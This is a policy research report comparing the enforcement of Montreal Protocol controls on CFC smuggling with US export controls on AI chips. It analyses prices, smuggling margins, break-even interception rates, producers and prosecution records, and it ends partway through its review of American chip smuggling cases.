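# Lessons from CFC smuggling for enforcing AI chip export controls

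## The two trades and the rules that created them

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Manufacturers once used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foams. Rich countries stopped making them in the mid-1990s under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty to protect the ozone layer. Factories elsewhere kept making them, and smugglers soon supplied a black market in the countries that had stopped.

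The newer illicit trade is in AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China since October 2022, and smugglers have been moving them there through other countries. Much of this trade is diversion, in which goods are sold lawfully for one buyer, place or use but end up with another that the rules forbid. A transit country is one that the goods cross on the way to their declared or real destination.

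In both cases, the law cut off supply of a product in one part of the world, where buyers still wanted it, while the product stayed legal and plentiful in another. Governments have policed the trade in ozone-depleting gases for about thirty years and the trade in AI chips for about four. Those enforcing the chip controls are still choosing their tools, so it is reasonable to ask which of the tools used against the illegal trade in ozone-depleting gases would work for chips.

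### CFCs and the staggered phase-out

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It first covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used to put out fires. Later agreements tightened the limits on HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses and do less damage to the ozone layer. All of these are ozone-depleting substances (ODS). CFC-12, a refrigerant that traders also call R12, matters most for the history of smuggling.

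The treaty set different deadlines for different countries. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, traces the timetable and the illegal trade that followed. The agency is a campaign group that has investigated the smuggling of ozone-depleting substances since the mid-1990s, often undercover. The European Union banned CFC production in 1995 and the United States in 1996, both with exceptions. Developing countries that fell under Article 5 of the Protocol had a ten-year grace period before controls applied and could keep producing CFCs until 2010. China's output rose almost tenfold, from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 tonnes in 1996, the year the American ban began.

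Demand for CFCs in rich countries continued after production ended. The early bans stopped factories from making CFC-12 and importers from bringing in new supplies, but owners could keep using machines built for it. A refrigerator or car air conditioner that leaked still needed more CFC-12 unless its owner paid to convert or replace it.

They also left several legal channels open, and these matter because smugglers worked through them:

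- Trade in recycled ODS was unrestricted. Gas recovered from an old refrigerator is the same substance as gas fresh from a factory ("virgin" gas, in the trade), so a false certificate could turn a forbidden import into a permitted one.
- Factories in rich countries could still make CFCs for "essential uses" and for the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries. European plants were therefore producing lawfully for export after 1995.
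- European customs rules let companies bring CFCs in for repackaging, under a scheme called inward processing relief, provided that the gas then left for a lawful market. A smuggler could declare a destination in Latin America and send the cargo somewhere else.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, blames the staggered timetable and these exceptions for the growth of the black market. The group has reasons to stress loopholes, but the sequence of events supports its explanation. Large-scale smuggling into the United States appeared just as production there ended. When governments later set separate deadlines for HCFCs (2020 for rich countries, 2030 for developing ones), illegal trade again appeared first in the United States and Europe.

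The developing countries' grace period accounts for much of the smuggled supply. A good part of the rest came from Russia, which had no grace period but had failed to stop making new CFCs on time. Russia was the source of most of the contraband in the first American cases, and China took over as the main source a little later. Investigators also began to hear of CFC smuggling into developing countries around the turn of the century, once a freeze on production and consumption took effect there.

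### AI chips and how they reach customers

In this report, an AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models and powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Nvidia is the best-known designer, and AMD is another. US rules classify the chips mainly by "total processing performance", a score that combines how many operations a chip performs each second with the length of the numbers it handles. Some rules add a second measure, how fast the chip can move data in and out of its memory. Because chips differ in power, researchers add them up in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100.

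Buyers seldom want a loose chip. They want servers, which hold several chips each, and a large AI developer wants data centres with thousands of servers. The route from designer to data centre can be short or long. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the main channels:

- Some customers buy directly from a designer such as Nvidia.
- Others buy from a server builder, for instance Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE.
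- Others again buy through distributors and resellers. There are only a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. They rarely sell to the final customer themselves and instead supply resellers, a scattered population of smaller firms all over the world.

The long route is the hard one to police, because a designer may have excellent records of its own sale to a distributor but none of the sale two steps later that put the chips in a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under present American rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods. This standard is stricter than it sounds, because warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and a company may not protect itself by refusing to look.

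The reseller is also liable, even if it is a foreign firm that has never done business in the United States, because American export law still applies to the goods after they leave the country. Holding such a firm to account is harder. US officials can impose a civil penalty on their own authority, but a criminal case requires an indictment and then an extradition, and tracing the goods through the firm's books may be impractical without help from the government of the country where it is based.

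### The American rules in order

The agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its main steps on AI chips have been these:

- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), announced limits on China's ability to buy and to manufacture certain high-end chips.
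- October 2023: A package of rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security presented in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) revised and reinforced those limits.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with three tiers of countries, which BIS never enforced.
- April 2025: The Trump administration placed new restrictions on certain companies' chips, the best known being Nvidia's H20, a less powerful model designed for the Chinese market.
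- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to licensed exports to China of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200, with each application judged case by case.
- November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended licensing to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies and to exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion.

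BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the 2025 worldwide rule, two days before companies had to comply, but it left the text in the regulations. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey from the summer of 2026, still described the rescission as informal. BIS formally repealed the worldwide rule through the November 2026 rule, which took effect on 19 November according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A companion rule, which BIS published one day after the worldwide rule in January 2025 to make chip factories and packaging firms check their customers more closely, remained in force throughout.

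The November documents use "super intelligence" or "SI" where older rules use "artificial intelligence" or "AI", as in the title of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An executive order changed the wording, but the chips are the same.

BIS requires a licence to export a controlled chip from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. The rules also cover many chips made abroad, since US law can apply to a foreign-made product if its maker relied on American technology or software. Licensing depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the buyer is. A company with its headquarters in China, or with a Chinese parent, needs a licence for a controlled chip even in a data centre in a third country.

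A licence requirement is also not always a ban, because the outcome depends on the policy officials use to judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while under case-by-case review the outcome is open. The January 2026 rule moved H200-class chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, and on conditions that include testing by an independent American laboratory and a cap on volume. Re-exports stayed under a presumption of denial. An H200 sent from California with a licence is therefore lawful in China, while an identical H200 that a reseller ships there from Singapore without one is contraband. The two chips differ in their history and paperwork, so inspecting them may not reveal which is illegal. Customs officers had a similar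 problem with "recycled" CFC-12.

The rules for CFCs, with few exceptions, grew steadily tighter. The rules for chips have also tightened over the long run, but Morrison Foerster describe the expansion as coming "in fits and starts", and the January 2026 change loosened them. This makes figures for chip smuggling hard to compare across years, since a sale that would almost certainly have been refused a licence in 2025 might have received one in 2026.

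### A treaty and a national law

The main legal difference between the two cases is who agreed to the rules. The CFC controls came from a treaty that the importing states had joined. A trader who smuggled new CFC-12 into Miami or Rotterdam therefore broke the importing country's own law, which local customs officers and prosecutors enforced. The same became true in developing countries as their limits took effect.

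The chip controls are mainly the law of one exporting country, the United States. China has not agreed to keep the chips out, and selling them there is legal under Chinese law. The American licence requirement also covers transfers within China, so such a sale can be an offence under US law, but BIS has no police powers there. Enforcement therefore has to happen before the chips reach China, in the United States or a transit country, or afterwards from outside China, through penalties on firms that still need something from the American market.

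The contrast is not total. The Montreal Protocol did not require its members to license imports and exports of ozone-depleting substances until it was amended in 1997, when smuggling was already well under way. A producing country also had less reason to monitor its exports than a country with a ban had to monitor its imports. Control in those years was therefore weak at the source and stronger at the destination, which is roughly the reverse of the position for chips.

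### What the comparison rests on

No published study appears to test directly whether the methods that worked against CFC smuggling would work against chip smuggling. Any lessons for chip enforcement therefore have to be inferred from separate evidence about each trade.

Some of the evidence concerns the goods: their price, manufacturers, lifespan and value density (price divided by weight). Court cases and undercover inquiries show how individual smugglers worked, but only those who were caught or who talked. Analysts can estimate volume from trade records, particularly by using mirror statistics, which compare one country's reported exports with its partner's reported imports. Remote measurement provides a check that does not rely on paperwork.

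Technical tests also provide evidence. For CFCs, chemical analysis identifies what is in a cylinder. For chips, the equivalents are attestation and location verification. In attestation, a chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. Location verification estimates where an installed chip is, for example by timing its replies to servers at known places.

Licensing and customs programmes also provide evidence. Those for ozone-depleting substances include informal prior informed consent (iPIC), a voluntary arrangement in which the exporting country's ozone office asks its counterpart in the importing country to confirm a shipment before licensing it. Those for chips include the end-use check, in which officials visit to see whether exported goods are where, and with whom, the exporter said they would be. Finally, before-and-after comparisons show how smuggling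 responded when a government changed the supply of a product or the demand for it.

The evidence on both trades is uneven. The ozone record is long, but much of it comes through a campaign group that wanted stricter enforcement. The chip record is short, and some of the most detailed accounts come from people with a similar position. Avellar and Grunewald, for example, call export controls "an indispensable tool" for the United States. These commitments don't make the facts wrong, but they are a reason to prefer court findings, customs data and physical measurements where these exist.

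## Price, bulk, producers and lifetime of the goods

The German firm Taifun imported 650 tonnes of CFCs from China over three years in the 1990s. If all of it was CFC-12, bought and sold at the prices the Environmental Investigation Agency reports for the time, the gross margin was about $21 million, or a little over $40 million in today's money. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors accused a group of making $21.2 million, after the cost of the goods, by smuggling 74 AI servers into China, according to *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

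The two goods compare as follows:

| | CFC-12, late 1990s | AI chips, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Value density | $2 per kg in China, $35 in the EU (about $4 and $70 in today's money) | About $3,600 per kg for an eight-chip server, if it weighs 150 kg |
| Mark-up | About 17 times | 1.5 to 2 times in 2025; asking prices of 2.5 to 6 times in late 2026 |
| Producers | Factories in China, India, Russia and Europe | A few designers, one dominant chip factory owner, three main memory makers |
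| Interchangeability | Any maker's gas works in any CFC-12 machine | Nvidia models partly replace one another; Chinese chips need different software |
| Individual identity | None | Serial numbers, and on some chips a secret key |
| Lifetime | Until it leaks out | Several years |
| What the user needs | A cylinder and a mechanic | Power, cooling, racks, fast networking, software and repairs |

### Value by weight

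CFC-12 cost about $2 per kg in China while European buyers paid $35 per kg for gas they believed was recycled. Chinese traders quoted undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency similar prices of $2 per kg for gas in one-tonne tanks and $2.45 per kg for a containerload. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so $2 and $35 then are about $4 and $70 today.

For chips, the natural unit is the server. GZERO Media values the 74 servers in the Taiwanese case at roughly $40 million, or about $540,000 each, but doesn't specify whether the group paid or charged that sum. It is probably close to the lawful purchase price, because The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April 2026, gives a US price of about $550,000 for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, the model in the Taiwanese case. Malaysian customs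 officers later found $12 million of chips in 30 servers, or $400,000 per server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

The weight is less certain. GZERO describes some of these machines as about the size of a refrigerator and weighing several thousand pounds, which sounds more like a full rack than a single eight-chip server. The price is about $3,600 per kg if the server alone weighs 150 kg, or about $400 per kg if the weight is 3,000 pounds (1,360 kg). Even the lower figure is nearly six times the inflation-adjusted European price of CFC-12, and the higher one is about fifty times.

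In 2000, Malaysian customs seized four shipping containers holding 4,600 cylinders of CFCs. If each cylinder held 13.6 kg, a common size, each container carried almost 16 tonnes. That much would have cost about $31,000 in China and sold for about $550,000 in Europe, or about $1.1 million in today's money. Two AI servers cost the same, so a chip smuggler can move the same value with far less cargo, and freight is a small part of the cost.

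The size of the servers prevents smuggling by suitcase, but it is little obstacle to a firm that sends them as ordinary freight with false papers. Much of the contraband CFC travelled this way. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the servers are too big to smuggle, but the alleged Taiwanese operation used forklifts and shipping containers, according to New York Times reporting cited by GZERO.

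The gas did have one physical advantage for smugglers, who could divide it into lots of any size. Traders on the border between Nepal and India carried cylinders across in sacks and on handcarts. Smugglers can't divide a server without taking it apart, although some chips also come on separate cards. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, they claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for cards. CNAS considers these numbers unreliable, but they suggest that smuggled chips circulate in both forms.

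### Mark-up and the chance of interception

The value of goods relative to their weight and volume affects the cost of carrying and hiding them. The mark-up affects how many seizures a smuggler can afford.

Suppose a smuggler pays C for each unit and resells it for R, and customs intercept a share p of the shipments. If interception costs the smuggler only the goods, each unit bought brings in (1 − p) × R on average. Smuggling pays as long as:

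(1 − p) × R > C

The smuggler breaks even when p = 1 − C/R. This depends only on the ratio of the two prices, so weight and inflation don't affect it.

Smugglers who bought CFC-12 at $2 and sold it at $35 would have broken even with about 94% of their shipments seized. No border agency inspects enough cargo to seize that share, so seizures alone could not have made this trade unprofitable.

Chips had a much thinner margin in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that they resold for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which gives a break-even point of 33% to 50%. Individual deals varied more widely. Epoch lists one trader who resold about $50 million of chips for $103 million (a break-even point of 51%) and another who resold $180 million of chips for $230 million (22%).

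The Taiwanese case offers a rough check. If the 74 servers cost $40 million and the group made a profit of $21.2 million, it sold them for about $61 million, a mark-up of 1.5 and a break-even point of 35%. Customs stopped another 56 servers before export, 43% of the 130 that the group had obtained. At $540,000 each, those 56 cost about $30 million, more than the alleged profit on the rest. The seizure alone would then have made the operation unprofitable, provided that the smugglers bore the loss. They may not have, because prosecutors claim that a distributor had advanced the money for the purchase.

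Prices in China have since risen a long way. For a server with eight of Nvidia's newest available chips, press reports give this series:

- July 2025: 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) for a B200 machine, about 50% above the US price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, which draws on the Financial Times. Break-even: 33%.
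- Late 2025: about 4 million yuan for the newer B300 machine, against about $500,000 in the United States, according to The Standard. Break-even: about 12%.
- April 2026: about 7 million yuan ($1 million), against $550,000. Break-even: 45%.
- June 2026: more than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), a Financial Times figure that Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, sets against a US price of about $400,000. Break-even: 64%, or 50% at the April US price.
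- November and December 2026: about 22 million yuan ($3 million), against US listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), a reposted commentary on South China Morning Post reporting. Break-even: 60% to 75%. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports asking prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US level. Break-even: 80% to 83%.

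The last figures are resellers' asking prices, so they may not show what smugglers earn. One reseller in Shenzhen said that B300 servers had long been out of stock, according to the Taiwanese news report *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). The US price used for comparison also varies by a factor of three between reports. Still, the rise within China is too large for these differences to explain, and it makes the usual mark-up of 1.5 to 2 times out of date for the newest chips.

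Enforcement seems to have caused part of the rise. Reuters' sources attributed the shortage in the spring to a crackdown on smuggling, particularly the US prosecution in March of a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro. Demand was also growing. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of the text that AI systems process worldwide had risen from 5% to 32% in a year. The gap widened in November, after the new American rule on overseas data centres. Rents for B300 servers rose by nearly 10% in China, while the hourly rent for one chip in the United States fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19.

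This complicates the break-even calculation, because p and R are not independent. When customs and prosecutors stop more chips, the rest become scarcer and more expensive, so the remaining smugglers can lose more shipments and still profit. An interception rate of 40% would have made the trade unprofitable at late-2025 prices but not at April 2026 prices. Higher prices still serve the purpose of the controls, even when smugglers grow rich, because Chinese buyers get fewer chips for the same money.

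The formula also leaves out freight, bribes and the upkeep of front companies, which add to C, and the fines and prison that smugglers can face on top of losing the goods. If a smuggler who is caught also pays a fine F, the break-even point becomes (R − C)/(R + F). A fine equal to the purchase price would have lowered the break-even point for CFC-12 only from 94% to 89%. For chips resold at 1.5 times the purchase price, the same fine lowers it from 33% to 20%, and at twice the price from 50% to 33%. Penalties of a given size relative to the value of the goods therefore deter smuggling more where the margin is thin. Prison is harder to express in money, but it is likely to matter most to people with a legitimate career to lose, such as sales managers.

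Detection after the sale is another omission. Epoch points out that detecting a smuggling operation is easier than intercepting a shipment, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. A smuggler might therefore lose few shipments and still face a high risk of eventual prosecution. But agencies need money to pursue such cases. CNAS estimated that smugglers had earned about $140 million from three reported deals, while BIS's annual enforcement budget was about $55 million.

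Smuggling can be large even when the margin is thin, as a CFC case from South Asia illustrates. Around 2000, India taxed CFC imports at 54% and Nepal at 5%. If importers in both countries paid 100 rupees for the same amount of gas before tax and passed the tax on, it would have sold for 105 rupees in Nepal and 154 in India. That is a mark-up of 1.47 and a break-even point of 32%, close to the lower estimate for chips in 2025. Smugglers still moved an estimated 880 tonnes into India in about eighteen months, equal to 12% of the country's annual consumption. This margin was enough because so few consignments were at risk.

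### How many producers

Several countries made CFCs during the 1990s, including China, India, Russia and some members of the European Union. The product was the same everywhere, so a smuggler who lost one supplier could switch to another, as happened when Chinese CFCs displaced Russian ones. The CFCs that reached India through Nepal came mostly from Europe.

AI chips come from far fewer producers. Nvidia and AMD design most of the controlled models, and Nvidia is by far the larger of the two. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors, and The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* describes it as heading the supply chain Nvidia depends on. Taiwan makes more of the advanced chips used in AI than any other place, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China*. The chips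 also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers beside the processor. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of it. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the world's supply of this memory.

A government that wants to change how AI chips are made or recorded therefore needs to deal with only a handful of companies. With CFCs, it would have needed the agreement of chemical firms and ministries in several countries, some of which were earning money from the illegal trade. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that concentrated manufacturing makes it feasible to build controls into the chips themselves, but warns that the opportunity is shrinking. Ansari cites an estimate that the more ambitious mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. Other producers could catch up during those five and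 a half to eight years.

Chips have reached China even though few companies make them, because they leave the manufacturer lawfully and then pass through many hands. The concentration still means that a buyer of B300 servers must first persuade a company that has reason to refuse, or find someone inside it who will help, whereas a buyer of Chinese CFC-12 could ask a trader for a quote and a false label.

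### China's own chips

Chinese chip makers weaken the comparison with CFCs because they offer buyers in China a legal alternative, and they already have a substantial share of the market there. In April 2026, Reuters put Nvidia's share at 55% and AMD's at 4%, leaving about 41% for all other suppliers, including Huawei and its domestic rivals.

Epoch counts alleged diversions of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It describes this as about a quarter of the computing capacity that China had imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic total of around 1.2 million. Nvidia's H20, the weaker model for the Chinese market, supplied some 220,000 of that total. The rest includes other legal imports as well as Chinese production, so China made at most about one million H100-equivalents over the whole period.

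Chinese companies have still had reasons to prefer American chips. CNAS names better performance, larger supply and more mature software. It found that only two of 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Software is a large part of the difficulty of switching, because many developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to adapt them to Chinese chips.

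By late 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips, according to Reuters reporting that 方 summarises. Beijing had been pressing companies to make this change, and the shortage of Nvidia hardware left them with less choice.

Few companies would pay $3 million for a smuggled B300 server if a Chinese machine did the same work for much less, so at least some buyers still find domestic chips a poor substitute. The number of such buyers is unclear from the price, because a few determined customers competing for very few servers could push the price this high while most of the market moved to Huawei.

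Because of substitutes, a fall in chip smuggling would also be weaker evidence of success than a fall in CFC smuggling was. A garage that switched from CFC-12 to a legal substitute, HFC-134a, stopped buying smuggled gas and stopped harming the ozone layer. When a Chinese AI company switches from smuggled Nvidia chips to Huawei's, the smuggling ends but the company still gets the computing power that the controls were supposed to limit. Huang argues that the restrictions have also encouraged China to build an industry that may eventually rival American firms. He has an obvious interest in selling to China, but the budgets for 2027 are consistent with his prediction.

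CFCs were also easier to disguise than chips. Around 2000, a 13.6 kg cylinder of HFC-134a, the replacement for CFC-12, sold for $90, while the same quantity of CFC-12 sold for $40. Smugglers labelled CFC-12 as HFC-134a and sold it at the higher price, so some customers bought contraband without knowing. Once a mechanic had put smuggled CFC-12 into a machine, it was indistinguishable from lawful CFC-12. Nvidia's chips are partly interchangeable, and the Shenzhen reseller without B300s was steering customers towards the older H200, H100 and A100. But a buyer can tell which model has arrived, and each chip has a serial number that may link it to an earlier sale.

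### A gas that leaks and a machine that lasts

A smuggled shipment of CFC-12 met demand only temporarily, because old machines leaked and needed topping up. Once the gas escaped into the air, much of the evidence of smuggling was lost.

AI chips stay useful for years. Buyers in Shenzhen still want the A100, which dates from 2020. Each smuggled server adds to a stock of computing power, so a shipment missed in 2026 may still matter in 2030. Seizing a server is more valuable for the same reason, since it removes several years of use. The server also stays in one place with its parts intact, so investigators can still look for it long after the sale.

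A chip can lose value while it still works, because newer models normally make older ones less attractive. President Trump has suggested that Washington might allow sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, in two to three years, once better hardware exists. Delaying buyers' access to chips therefore achieves something that delaying access to CFCs could not, because CFCs stored for two years cool a refrigerator as well as fresh ones. In 2026, though, Chinese prices for B300 servers rose so quickly that anyone with spare ones gained by waiting to sell.

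Rental prices also indicate how scarce the chips have become. Eight B300s rent for about $57.50 an hour in the United States. Freedom Bunker calculates that the $3 million a Chinese buyer pays for one server would rent the same capacity there for about six years, which may exceed the server's useful life. In China in April, when a server cost 7 million yuan, the highest rents were 190,000 yuan a month. At that rate, an owner needed about 37 months to recover the purchase price, excluding electricity and staff costs.

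AI servers also need more support after purchase than CFCs did. A mechanic at any garage could put CFC-12 into a car in a few minutes. An AI server needs a building with enough power and cooling, a fast network connection to other servers, software updates and occasional repairs. Nvidia refuses to service diverted machines and has called unlawful diversion "a recipe for failure". But the company has good reason to discourage buyers, and the size of the Chinese market suggests that many of them manage without its help. Reselling and repairing the chips is legal in China, so local firms can do both openly.

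These physical needs give inspectors a simple check for any large order, which is whether the declared site could run the equipment. In the Taiwanese case, it apparently could not. Inspectors visited the data centre in September 2025 and found a working site without the racks, power or bandwidth for 130 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. The sale went ahead without objection.

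## What prosecutions and undercover inquiries show

Most of what outsiders know about smugglers' methods comes from prosecutions, like the one in Taiwan, or from investigators who posed as customers. Prosecutors have to back up what they allege, but an indictment is only an accusation until the defendant pleads guilty or a court convicts, and most of the chip cases have not reached that stage. Undercover investigators hear traders describe the business in their own words, but a trader who wants an order may exaggerate, and an offer of contraband doesn't prove that anyone delivered it.

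### The CFC cases

American authorities uncovered the first major cases of CFC smuggling in the mid-1990s through Operation Cool Breeze, which centred on Florida and the port of Miami. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, most of the gas came from Russia and passed through brokers in Europe. The brokers sent it to the United States under transit rules, with papers naming lawful markets in Latin America and the Caribbean as the final destination, and then sold it in the United States. One Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes and filed false manifests to show that the gas had left again. Its manager received a five-year prison sentence.

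US authorities estimated that smugglers brought in 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1994–95. If the shipper's 3,000 tonnes were all CFC-12 and all arrived in that period, the firm handled 20% to 40% of the estimated total.

A British company in the same trade should have aroused suspicion sooner. In 1995 it obtained a licence from the European Commission to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia. Russia was still making new CFCs and gave nobody a reason to recover old ones, so it was very unlikely to have that much used gas to sell. The cargo went through Britain under inward processing relief and ended up on the American market. An official could have caught this without opening a cylinder, by asking where the used gas was supposed to have come from. Asking whether a data centre has enough power for 130 servers is the same kind of check.

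Taifun, the German firm, described its Chinese CFCs and halons in shipping documents as R-227, a legal substitute that no Chinese factory made at the time. It falsely told customers that the gas was recycled from German military stockpiles. A Belgian buyer grew suspicious when a consignment arrived in cylinders with Chinese markings. Tests found none of the impurities that recycled gas would have contained. The buyer went to the authorities, who intercepted another 150 tonnes at Rotterdam.

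In 2001 Taifun's director received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000, in the first case of its kind to reach a court in the European Union. The fine was about 1% of the $21 million gross margin estimated earlier for the firm's CFCs alone. A fine that small would have done little to deter a smuggler, even one who was certain of paying it.

In 1997 the Environmental Investigation Agency used seizures, sales approaches and trade research to list suspect Chinese companies, and set up a front company to ask them for CFCs for the European market. Taifun's main supplier quickly quoted a price and offered fake recycling certificates. The head of another company, Ningbo Sino-Resource, offered a way around the purity test that had exposed Taifun. He said that some clients asked his firm to make new CFC-12 less pure so that it would pass as recycled.

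When investigators met traders in China the following year, the usual disguise had changed, and sellers now offered CFC-12 labelled as HCFC-22, which was still legal in Europe. One company claimed to have supplied an Italian buyer with about six containers a year since 1995. If each container held 16 tonnes, as estimated earlier for the Malaysian seizure, that would be nearly 100 tonnes a year. Ningbo Sino-Resource told the investigators that many of its customers wanted the same false label.

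They approached Ningbo Sino-Resource again in 2005. By then the firm had a new name, and China had introduced export licences and was closing its CFC factories. The sales manager admitted that the company had used up its licence but offered to ship CFC-12 in packaging for HFC-134a, another legal substitute.

The investigators' eight years of contact with one supplier provide unusual evidence of a firm adapting to each new rule by changing the label on the same product. The investigators chose companies they already suspected, so the results don't show how the average Chinese exporter behaved. They also don't show how much the firm shipped. But the method would be cheap to repeat with chip resellers. An investigator could ask the same firms for the same server every year and record the price, the delivery time and the kind of false paperwork offered.

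### The American task force

The United States set up a task force on CFC smuggling in 1995, with members from the FBI, customs, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department. From 1998 to mid-2003, 119 defendants pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Courts imposed a total of 76 years in prison, $40 million in fines and $30 million in restitution, and the authorities seized 900 tonnes of CFCs.

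This works out at about 22 defendants a year, with an average of less than eight months in prison each. The seizures over five and a half years amounted to only 6% to 12% of what US authorities thought had come in illegally in 1994–95, far too little to make smuggling unprofitable at 1990s profit margins. If the task force deterred smugglers, it was probably by convicting so many of them.

In *Unfinished Business*, a 2001 report for the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, Clark and Newman credit the task force with scaring off many of those involved, although they also mention tighter import procedures. They still considered the United States a lucrative market. In September 2000, customs officers in Florida found 90 cylinders of CFCs hidden aboard a boat from the Bahamas, only a little over a tonne if the cylinders were the common 13.6 kg size. Another cargo had travelled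 from the Far East through two European ports with papers for a Caribbean island, but its packaging suggested that it was meant for American buyers. Smugglers were thus still using false destinations, as they had in the Cool Breeze years.

### The chip cases so far

On 17 November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said the Trump administration had charged 17 people with smuggling chips, in six investigations. They did not name the investigations. The table below also lists six American cases, involving at least 15 people and one company, so these may be largely the same ones.

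| Case | Scale | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | One man and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; two more men charged and in custody in December 2025 |
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought by a pass-through company, $510 million of it allegedly sent to China in a few weeks | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges; one is a fugitive |
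| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million | Owner indicted in September 2026 and arrested on 1 October |
| Orders in the name of Thai companies | One order of about $170 million | Three men charged in March 2026 |
| Janford Realtor | Hundreds of chips | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Californian conspiracy case | Not stated | One Chinese national sentenced in June 2026 |
| Taiwan | 74 servers, about $40 million | Nine people indicted in 2026 |

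Gatekeeper is the best established of the large cases because it produced guilty pleas. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misrepresented the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips. The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for February 2026, but the outcome is unclear.

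The $160 million overstates what China received. *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* (Covering Katy News) reports that prosecutors estimated that chips worth about $50 million got there. They also claimed to have kept about $100 million more from going overseas, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). But Hsu had paid his supplier only $53 million, so he had probably ordered but not yet paid for much of the hardware that prosecutors count as stopped. The operation was valuable because it kept him from expanding, but he may have lost little of the stock he had already paid for.

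The public record shows no convictions of the other two men in Gatekeeper. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of having workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", before export. They accuse Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese technology company, of helping to recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreeing to tell them not to mention China.

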